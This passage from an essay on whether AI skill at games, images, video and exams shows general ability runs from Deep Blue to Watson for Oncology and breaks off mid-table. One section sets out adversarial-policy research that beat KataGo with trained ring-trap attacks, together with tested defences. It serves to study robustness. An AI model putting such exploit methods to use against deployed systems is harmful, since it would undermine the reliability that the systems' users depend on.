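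Within its limits, though, such a machine can play moves that look brave. *A Chess-Playing Machine* (Shannon, 1950), a companion article for the general public, gives a position where the program would sacrifice a rook and then its queen, and checkmate with a knight on the next move. Amateurs often miss combinations like this. The program can give up its strongest piece without the nerve a person would need, because its formula values checkmate more than a queen.

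Shannon also saw that programmers could change a machine's apparent style by adjusting a few numbers. Heavier penalties for weak pawns would produce a cautious positional player, and deeper search of forcing moves would produce an attacking one.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue was a much faster and more elaborate version of this design. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, describes it in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006). The machine had roughly 500 chess processors attached to an IBM parallel computer. By 1997 the processors could recognise about 8,000 board patterns, and checking more patterns didn't slow the search because they were built into the chips. Deep Blue also had databases with the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces and some with six.

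Dividing the search among so many processors was difficult because pruning depends on knowing how good the best alternative is. A processor that starts without this information wastes time on moves that another processor's results have already ruled out. Campbell's team had the machine set limits on a position's likely value before dividing the work.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million moves a second, according to Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). At that rate, examining Shannon's billion positions would take about five seconds.

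The numbers still needed human judgement. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the machine almost daily and reported moves that looked stupid. Campbell then had to work out whether the fault lay in the search, the scoring or Benjamin's judgement. Search also hid many mistakes. Campbell recalled that programmers could find horrendous errors in the code of a chess program that still played reasonably, because looking ahead helped it avoid disastrous moves.

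Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. Davis wrote after that match, when the machine could beat almost anyone, and said Hofstadter's forecast had already failed. Deep Blue couldn't discuss poetry, and it couldn't answer elementary questions about chess either. Davis's examples were:

- If a bishop is on a black square now, will it ever be on a white one?
- Is there a position in which whichever side is to move can checkmate the other?
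- What is checkmate?

Deep Blue had no means of answering questions in English, so its silence is like that of an ape that cannot speak because it has the wrong vocal tract. Its rules for moving bishops imply the answer to the first question, and it could detect checkmate. Its design is stronger evidence of its limits. Its designers knew that it held its chess knowledge in a form that could be used only to choose moves, and that no other part of the machine could apply that knowledge to a different problem.

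Davis thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out what kind of opponent he faced and exploiting its weaknesses. Davis conceded that a later program might overcome this advantage in chess, but argued that a reasoner able to abstract would still be far more adaptable in other tasks. A program did overcome it the next year, when Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½.

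### Two strange moves in 1997

Deep Blue played two moves in the rematch that people have taken as signs of a deeper mind. Press accounts often confuse them, although they came in different games and had different causes.

Deep Blue was losing game one, on 3 May, when it moved a rook to a square that worsened its position on its 44th move. Kasparov won a move later. Campbell told the radio producer Stephanie Foo, in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program had been considering a move that would prolong the game when a bug made it switch to a random one. He said he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, says that Kasparov attributed the move to "superior intelligence" and repeats the writer Nate Silver's suggestion that this belief led to his defeat in game two.

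Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that, according to Kasparov, the bug had no effect on his play. Campbell admitted that he was offering a theory, so the famous story that a software error unnerved Kasparov remains unproven.

The second move came around move 37 of game two, on 4 May. According to Greengard, Kasparov had set the kind of trap that computers always fell for. Deep Blue avoided it and played a strong, quiet bishop move. Kasparov wrote afterwards that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", and he accused IBM of cheating. But the move was not a bug, and Deep Blue needed no human help to find it. Campbell said in 2005 that newer programs, given enough time, could find practically every move Deep Blue had played.

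Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) conflates events from games one and two. It quotes Kasparov's remark about danger, which fits game two, but attributes it to the bug from game one.

Near the end of game two, Deep Blue mistakenly moved its king to a square that would have let Kasparov force a draw by checking it endlessly. Kasparov resigned instead, and his friends told him about the draw the next morning. Campbell and Greengard disagree about which move had shaken him, but both say he resigned because he didn't believe the machine could have allowed a draw. Greengard said Kasparov would have tried for the draw against a person.

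It was reasonable to look for depth in a strange move. Campbell's team had often taken a move for a bug and then found that every alternative lost, and as the programs improved, strange moves were nearly always good ones. Kasparov's mistake was to infer from one deep move that his opponent didn't blunder. He overgeneralised about how well the machine played chess, which is a separate question from what else it could do.

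### What chess taught AI researchers

Kasparov later wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. He also rejected the old belief that excellence at chess is a sign of general intelligence in people. He was taking the second of the two options Shannon had offered, which was to narrow the idea of thinking.

Ensmenger argues that computer chess produced few fundamental insights and did lasting harm to research by drawing attention away from methods with wider uses. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time by calling chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Because the fly suited the study of inheritance, that field flourished while embryology suffered. Chess similarly favored minimax, and researchers who wanted to win tournaments put their effort into deeper search and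 faster computers.

Campbell partly agrees. He said that pure brute force was in some sense a step back for AI if the goal was to imitate human thought, though it supported the engineering approach of doing whatever solves the problem. Ensmenger's case is convincing for the 1970s, his main subject, but games later proved more useful to research than his article suggests. He wrote in 2011, before AlphaGo, and DeepMind later used the self-play methods it had developed for Go to master chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

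AlphaZero's learning method was more general than the systems it produced. DeepMind used the same procedure for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game, and the network trained on Go could not play chess.

Hofstadter eventually moved towards Shannon's first option. By 2023 he counted Kasparov's defeat among the early events that had weakened his belief that machines would need hundreds of years to approach the human mind. Computer victories at Go, better machine translation and chatbots such as GPT-4 had weakened it further. He now thought the mind might be less complex than he had supposed, and the prospect of machines surpassing people terrified him.

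Deep Blue alone would be poor grounds for this change of mind. Victories by separate specialised machines mostly show how much specialised machines can do. GPT-4 is better evidence because a single system did many of the things on his list.

### How Go programs combine learning with search

Go was harder to program than chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A connected group of stones is captured and removed when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. A typical position allows hundreds of moves, compared with a few dozen in chess, and Go has no simple equivalent of counting a queen as nine pawns. Strong players rely on recognizing shapes. In the Nautilus article, the computer scientist Martin Müller says that recognizing shapes suits human perception but is hard to model in a program.

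DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned the missing judgement from data. Instead of Shannon's handwritten formula, programs of this type use two neural networks: a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position.

The program then searches, in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

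1. It starts at the current position and follows promising moves through the part of the tree it has already explored.
2. When it reaches a new position, it asks the networks for a winning chance and a list of likely moves.
3. It passes the winning chance back up the path and updates the average for every move along the way.
4. It repeats this many times and then usually plays the move it has tried most often.

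Each repetition is a "visit". At every step down the tree, a typical program picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where Q is the move's average result so far, p is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c controls how much the program explores. A move with a low p gets few visits at first, so the search spends most of its effort where the networks direct it. If the networks badly misjudge a kind of position, the program may need an enormous number of visits to discover the error.

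AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor AlphaZero, and the free program KataGo, learned by playing against themselves. After each game, training adjusts the policy to match the moves that the search ranked highest, and the value estimate to match the result. The networks are therefore trained on many positions, but only the kinds that arise when the program plays itself.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

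In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for positions that this training had missed. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and so should have been hard to exploit. With 4,096 visits per move, it is far stronger than any person.

Researchers trained a second program, the attacker, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies during its own search, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers. It started from random play and first faced an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a later version or one that searched more.

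The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that computer programs use. This was close to a technicality, so the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

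They repeated the training against the corrected KataGo, this time with about 14% of the computing power that KataGo's training had used. The new attacker won in a different way:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing rule. Without that rule, the attacker won slightly more often at 4,096 visits, taking 97.3% of games. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

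The attacker first places a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones, which the attacker then slowly surrounds. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. In one game that the researchers analysed, it could have saved its stones at any time before move 189, with moves that someone with a few months' experience might have found.

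The ring itself seems to cause the network's errors. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The best move stayed the same, and the score changed little or not at all. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Rings like this are rare in normal games, so self-play gives the network little training on them.

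More search does help. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the attacker learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, a billion visits still produced a losing move.

People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

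The attacker itself plays Go very badly. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 games on the public server it ranked among beginners. It predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, which may have caused some of its losses, but the researchers doubt that this made much difference.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

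*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. One was nine rounds of training, in each of which an attacker found a weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual network starts from small neighbourhoods and combines them, and KataGo's developer had suspected that this was why the program misjudged large rings.

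| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences gave some protection. A fresh attacker trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and attacks on the defended versions generally took more effort or won less often. Learning to resist a known attack also took little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

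Most of the reliable new attacks still used rings that differed in size or in the stones inside them. A person who has learned to defend against one version has little trouble with the next, but KataGo practised on many examples and still failed on new ones. What it learned didn't transfer fully even between variations of one trick in one game. The December 2023 version also had an unrelated weakness, giving away two stones for no benefit and letting a dead group come back to life.

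*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested the ring attack on a network that mixes transformer layers with the usual kind. Tseng and colleagues report that another team's hybrid of this sort was harder to fool but still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still used the attack as a leading example of how easily game-playing systems can be exploited. The newest KataGo network that Tseng's team attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the current version has the same weakness.

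### Ratings and blind spots

Chess and Go ratings turn a player's results into a single number that is supposed to predict results against everyone else. In the standard chess system, a player rated R_A can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

points per game against a player rated R_B. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. A win rate of 97% implies a lead of about 600 points, so its results against KataGo would make the attacker the strongest Go player in the world. But KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beat the attacker. No set of ratings can describe this circle, because each player would need a higher number than the next, all the way round to itself.

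KataGo's rating averages its performance over the positions that ordinary opponents produce. It is accurate for those positions, and professionals have good reason to train with the program. The attacker changed the mix of positions without making KataGo weaker, much as users in Vafa and colleagues' model change a chatbot's accuracy by asking it different questions. A high rating is therefore evidence of skill at Go as people normally play it, but weaker evidence of skill in positions that a determined opponent could create.

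People have blind spots too. Campbell compared human intuition to a set of censors that rule out senseless moves before a player considers them. These censors almost always work well, but they have small gaps, and Deep Blue won games with moves they would have rejected. Kasparov missed a draw against it that his friends could show him the next morning. Nobody has trained an attacker on thousands of games against a professional who can't remember the previous game, so people might look worse if they were tested the way programs are.

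This is a good reason not to conclude from the ring attack that KataGo's skill was fake. The comparison is still uneven, because beginners can avoid KataGo's weakness, and a professional who lost to the same trick three times would start to look out for it. Shannon warned in 1950 that an opponent who had beaten a fixed program once could win again by repeating the same moves, and he called the program's inability to learn from its mistakes its chief weakness. He proposed having the program choose at random between moves that were about equally good. That would stop an opponent from replaying a game exactly, but it gives little protection against a strategy that works from many positions. The ring attack is such a strategy, and human players have used it to beat at least five Go programs.

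## What image and video generators understand of what they draw

KataGo's blind spots made it lose games, so researchers could find them by looking for losses, but a picture can be wrong and still look excellent. Researchers who study image and video generators like to quote the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Taken literally, this means that understanding requires the ability to create. Someone who treats a convincing picture as proof of understanding assumes the reverse, that creating requires understanding. That assumption is fair for human illustrators, who can hardly learn to draw a rider on a horse without learning that the rider sits on top.

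### How a prompt becomes a picture

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, combined two techniques, diffusion and CLIP. In diffusion, developers add random noise to images and train a network to restore the originals. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new image. CLIP links images to words. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. DALL-E 2 used this similarity to steer the diffusion network towards images that fit the prompt.

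To restore damaged images, a network must learn a great deal about fur, glass and lighting, but it has much less need to learn who is doing what to whom. If nearly every training picture of a spoon and a cup has the spoon in the cup, the network can ignore the caption's grammar and still restore the picture. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, suggest that DALL-E 2 may have had only one explicit source of information about word order, the position labels in CLIP's text network, which later stages of processing could easily outweigh.

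### Relations in DALL-E 2

Marcus and Davis (2022) reported in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* that the system generally showed a feature specified in the caption, but not necessarily on the right object.

Conwell and Ullman measured how often this happened. They chose 15 relations, mostly from research on human perception and development. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involved an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". They made 75 short prompts by combining these relations with random picks from a list of 12 objects and characters. They kept the first 18 images for each prompt, 1,350 in all. Then 169 people each looked at the images for ten prompts and selected the ones that matched.

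On average, people accepted 22% of the images, including 17% of those showing physical relations and 28% of those showing relations with an agent. Results varied widely even within a single relation. People accepted 87% of the images of a child touching a bowl, but only 11% of those of a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup, but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that its successes probably came from familiar combinations in its training data, since anyone who knows what "touching" means can apply it to any two things.

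This explanation fits the results, but they couldn't check it because OpenAI hadn't published the training data. A monkey and an iguana may also just be harder to draw together than a child and a bowl. The weakness shrank quickly. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) repeated the test with DALL-E 3, and agreement increased for every relation. For "on", "near" and "in", agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%.

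### Drawing compared with recognising

People usually understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that generative models can skip this step because they train directly on expert work. Let g be performance at producing something and u performance at understanding it. For a task t, their hypothesis is

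$$g(\text{human},t) = g(\text{model},t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human},t) - u(\text{model},t) > \epsilon$$

where ε is a reasonably large gap. In words, a person who could draw as well as the model would understand the drawings much better than the model does.

To test this on images, the researchers gave Midjourney, a leading generator at the time, descriptions from four collections. They counted a success if people judged at least one of its four images correct. People and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, then chose between a correct image and a subtly wrong one that Midjourney had made from the same description. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

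| Source of descriptions | Midjourney drew it correctly | People chose correctly | OpenCLIP chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 85% | 86% | 63% |
| PaintSkill (objects, counts, positions) | 80% | 99% | 71% |
| T2I-CompBench (attributes and relations) | 71% | 94% | 69% |
| DrawBench (deliberately difficult prompts) | 63% | 100% | 69% |

OpenCLIP almost never made a mistake when the wrong image came from an unrelated description. In another test, people correctly answered 96–98% of questions about the content of Midjourney's images. The best version of BLIP-2, a model for answering questions about images, got 85–91% right, and Google's chatbot Bard got 56–74%.

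In 2023, AI was further ahead of ordinary people at making images than at recognising what was in them. This is surprising if we expect AI to find the same tasks hard that people do, since people find it hard to paint a realistic scene and easy to pick the right one of two scenes. But the image tests can't show that any one system drew things it didn't understand, because Midjourney did all the drawing and other systems did all the recognising.

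The tests on text avoid this problem because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote answers and also chose them from a list. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of them beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing the right one. The largest drop came when GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of a document. It scored 100% when the wrong options were about something else and 19% when they contained subtle errors. But GPT-4 had written those subtly wrong summaries itself, from source text that the researchers had altered, while people had written the correct ones, so part of the drop may reflect a preference for its own style. Tasks with strict rules, such as putting a certain word in a certain position, were an exception, because the models were often better at checking text than at writing it.

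Recognition is still a weak point in 2026. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions that Google researchers designed to be easy for people.

### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that a few months of research would fix DALL-E 2's trouble with complex prompts. A reader named Vitor replied that the trouble came from the lack of "an actual internal world model" and that solving it might be as hard as solving AI itself. They bet $100, as Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts.

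Under the terms of Alexander's bet, the best image generator available on 1 June 2025 would get ten tries at each of five prompts. The prompts included an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one image that was right in every detail.

| Date | Generator | Prompts solved | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
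| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with the agreed referee, Gwern, confirming the win |

Alexander had declared victory in September 2022, but the labelling company Surge AI accepted only one of the three pictures he counted. Its account of the bet compares DALL-E to a "bag-of-words model", which registers the words in a prompt but not how they fit together. For example, the astronaut often wore the lipstick in the 2022 images.

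The terms were generous. If a generator draws each prompt correctly on 20% of independent tries, its chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

and its chance of solving at least three prompts out of five is about 99%. A generator that was usually wrong could have won. According to Alexander, though, ChatGPT-4o got all five right on the first try, which is much better evidence than the bet required.

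In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet as written but disputed the suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality, roughly the ability to build wholes out of parts. Five prompts are a small sample, and these had been public for three years. ChatGPT-4o also failed a longer prompt Alexander tried afterwards, for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven with a key in its mouth. Alexander suspects the system loses track of long prompts much as people do after one hearing, but admits he can't prove it.

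Vitor's side still has the weaker case. Either image generators acquired a world model within three years, or the five prompts never required one. The pictures can't show which is true, but both possibilities undermine the view that the failures of 2022 marked a lasting limit. DALL-E 2 had struggled with a cup on a spoon. In April 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) shared an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle, with a police car in pursuit. The system had added a road sign of its own that read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". One picture that somebody chose to post is little evidence of reliability.

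### Sora as a world simulator

OpenAI's *Sora* (2024) introduced a video generator as a foundation for models that can "understand and simulate the real world", an ability OpenAI considered an important milestone toward AGI. The company also reported that Sora did not model breaking glass correctly and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. But OpenAI thought larger models might fix this, calling scale "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text to video generator*.

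The argument that video models understand what they draw is that they learn by predicting what belongs in a video, and predicting how a ball falls requires knowing something about gravity. But a model could instead copy common patterns from its training data. The two explanations lead to different predictions about unfamiliar scenes, where copying should fail.

In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested this with videos of simple simulated mechanics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) summarises their main finding, that larger models did not extend the laws of motion to conditions outside their training and instead imitated the nearest training example. A model trained only on fast balls might speed up a slow one. *PhysWeep* (2026) notes that the models did well within the range of their training.

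*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test that uses footage of 66 real scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model was given up to three seconds of video, or a single frame, and had to generate the next five seconds. The researchers compared where, when and how much movement occurred in the real and generated videos, and how closely the pixels matched. They filmed every scene twice and set the scale so that the second take would score 100.

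Google's VideoPoet scored highest of the eight models on physics, with 29.5. Sora scored lowest, with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro was shown two videos and asked which was generated, it correctly identified Sora's only 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics across the eight models. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but Sora's results alone show that a video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong.

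Sora also lost points because it often cut to a new shot or moved the camera despite instructions not to. Motamed and colleagues expected a version that kept the camera still to score much higher, so the test partly measured how well Sora followed instructions.

A later audit supports this suspicion. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear prompts for about a third of the videos and irrelevant movements in many of the recordings. They also ran OpenAI's newer Sora 2 on the original test:

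| Model | Prompts | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, in Motamed and colleagues' test | original | 10.0 |
| Sora 2, October 2025 (one run) | original | 42.8 |
| Sora 2, April 2026 | original | 12.7 |
| Sora 2, April 2026 | improved | 25.3 |

Better prompts helped Sora 2 largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed that its score fell between October and April but did not explain why. It seems unlikely that Sora 2 lost most of its ability to model physics in six months, so a low score on this test may reflect how it handles the camera more than how well it models physics. On the corrected test, with improved prompts, xAI's Grok Imagine Video scored highest of six models, at about 35 out of 100.

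### Measuring physics in 2026

A more direct method is to measure whether a video obeys a law. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, did this for 40 tasks. If someone throws a ball at 45 degrees with speed v, it rises to a height H and lands at a distance R, where g is the strength of gravity:

$$H = \frac{v^2}{4g}, \qquad R = \frac{v^2}{g}, \qquad \frac{H}{R} = \frac{1}{4}$$

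The speed and gravity cancel out, so a program can measure the ratio in pixels without knowing the scale of the scene.

The best of eight models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.8 out of 100. All eight scored above 93 on connected containers, in which a liquid should settle at the same level. They averaged 26.6 on free fall, where the distance fallen should grow with the square of the time, even though every clip passed a check for continuity. No model got any points for physics on a block of ice melting with a stone inside it.

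The measurements seem sound, since animations with correct physics scored 97.5 on average. But the free-fall result may not show a lack of understanding, because a human animator who knows how things fall might also draw the ball at slightly the wrong speed. The melting ice result is more worrying, because the model has to get a sequence of events right. *Apple-π* (2026) found a similar weakness in other tests, where video models could often follow a single law but did worse when one process had to start from the result of another.

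The models may already contain some of the missing knowledge. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* ran the generation process approximately backwards from real videos and examined the networks' internal states. These states contained a clear signal of whether a scene was physically plausible, even in models whose own videos broke the same physical laws. This is another case of performance falling short of competence, although the models don't necessarily use the signal that researchers can extract.

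### Visual tasks that nobody trained for

Some of the people who built Physics-IQ also helped produce the best evidence that video generation brings other abilities with it. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 an image and an instruction for each of 62 visual tasks, nearly all unlike anything its developers had trained it to do. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove blur, sort numbers and show how to roll a burrito, at least some of the time.

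The researchers measured performance on seven tasks more carefully. In one, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green circle without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten tries, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year before Veo 3. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at finding the edges of objects, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system.

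Success within ten tries measures Veo's best performance, as in Alexander's bet, and a robot in a real maze might not get ten tries. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a task that required completing a symmetrical pattern, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 to 64 percentage points. A language model also rewrites prompts before they reach Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone, so the rewriting is unlikely to explain the maze results.

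Even with these reservations, no chess program ever showed transfer on this scale. Someone who saw a good Veo 3 video and guessed that the system could do other visual tasks would often have been right. Within vision, then, the second premise of the skill-to-agency inference holds quite well.

### From prediction to action

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that in earlier AI research, a world model was part of an agent, which used it to practise in imagination before acting. When a video generator shows an apple falling, it may be doing so only because it was prompted to.

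An agent needs to know what would happen if it did one thing or another. Let s be the current situation, a a possible action, f(s, a) the predicted result and V a measure of how good that result is. A simple planner chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a V(f(s,a))$$

If a robot has to slide a full cup across a table, a useful generator would show the cup tipping over after a push near the rim and sliding after a push near the base. If it shows the cup sliding every time because the prompt mentions sliding, the planner can't use the predictions to choose between the two pushes. Blurry predictions would be fine as long as they correctly showed where the cup ended up.

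The robot would then have to make the push, compare the result with the prediction and plan again if the cup moved differently. Evaluators could count its successes on unfamiliar objects, then swap the generator for a much cruder predictor and count again. If the robot succeeded just as often with the cruder predictor, the generator's pictures weren't helping it.

Researchers are already building "world action models", which combine prediction with a choice of action, as Gao and colleagues note. Whether such a system can learn enough from watching videos is unresolved, and the survey *World Models* (2026) treats this as perhaps the most consequential open question in the field. Motamed and colleagues mention the worry that a model that only watches never sees the effects of its own interventions, as a child does with toys. Even a generator that passed the cup test would supply only f, because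 the goal is in V, and people choose that goal in this design.

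## Quizzes, exams and benchmarks as evidence of professional ability

People can argue indefinitely about how much skill a picture shows, because pictures have no pass mark. Professional exams seem to settle such arguments, because a licensing board has already decided which answers are right and how many a candidate needs. The public trusts people who pass to draft wills and treat infections, so when an AI system passes the same exam, it seems able to do the same work.

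Whether this does follow depends on the exam's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several ways to check it. For a bar exam, which American law graduates normally have to pass before they can practise, the checks would include:

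- **Content validity:** the questions cover every important part of legal work.
- **Ecological validity:** the tasks resemble what lawyers do in an office or a courtroom.
- **Predictive validity:** people with higher scores turn out to be better lawyers.
- **Convergent and discriminant validity:** scores rise and fall with other measures of legal ability, and not with measures of something else, such as typing speed.

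*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Researchers also use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding abilities that several tests share.

### What human exams leave out

An exam can be good evidence of professional ability in people but poor evidence of it in machines. Suppose 98% of law graduates can hold a sensible conversation with a client and notice that a page is missing from a contract. Exam writers have no reason to test these abilities, because hardly anyone would fail. An employer who hires a graduate with a good score will probably get them anyway, but only because nearly all law graduates have them, since the score itself is almost no evidence of them.

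Nobody knows the equivalent of that 98% for an AI system without measuring it. A high score may be good evidence of the abilities the exam tests, but evaluators have to check separately for the abilities its writers assumed every candidate would have. That assumption is the second premise of the skill-to-agency inference, and it is so reliable for human candidates that people rarely notice they are using it.

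Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a similar argument about single concepts. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts every relevant example into valid or invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

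An exam on a concept should have as few questions as possible, chosen so that nobody who misunderstands the concept can get them all right. Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and whenever they write one, so a question or two is enough to reveal the error.

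A language model might interpret a concept in a way that no person does, and could then answer every keystone question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for language models if the models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. That condition is stricter than necessary, because a test works if its questions reveal the mistakes that its takers make. Examiners who knew which mistakes language models make could in principle write a good test for them.

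### Watson from quiz show to cancer clinic

In 2006, the IBM scientist David Ferrucci proposed the project that became Watson, according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021). He wanted to advance the processing of ordinary language by building a computer that could win question-and-answer games. For each *Jeopardy!* clue, Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one against the evidence it found, and pressed the buzzer if the top score was high enough.

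AI experts described Watson's 2011 *Jeopardy!* victory as even more extraordinary than Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. It was also a more reasonable basis for expecting skill to transfer to medicine, because doctors have questions whose answers are somewhere in a mass of published text, while chess positions have little to do with their work. But a quiz clue has one agreed answer, and its writer has made sure that it contains enough information to find it. A patient's file may not contain enough information to answer the doctor's question.

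IBM sold hospitals a product called Watson for Oncology, which rated possible cancer treatments as recommended, worth considering or not recommended. A 2017 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that the recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. The doctors told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics, sometimes on thin evidence. Watson searched the medical literature only to supply background and supporting studies for recommendations that this training had already determined.

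Finding relevant text was the part of the product closest to the quiz, and even this could go wrong. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a chemotherapy drug for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had. The study covered the right disease and drug, which would often be close enough in a quiz.

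Most research on the product measured how often it agreed with local doctors. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine such studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven of them gave a full breakdown, covering 1,738 cases:

| Watson's rating of the treatment the doctors chose | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
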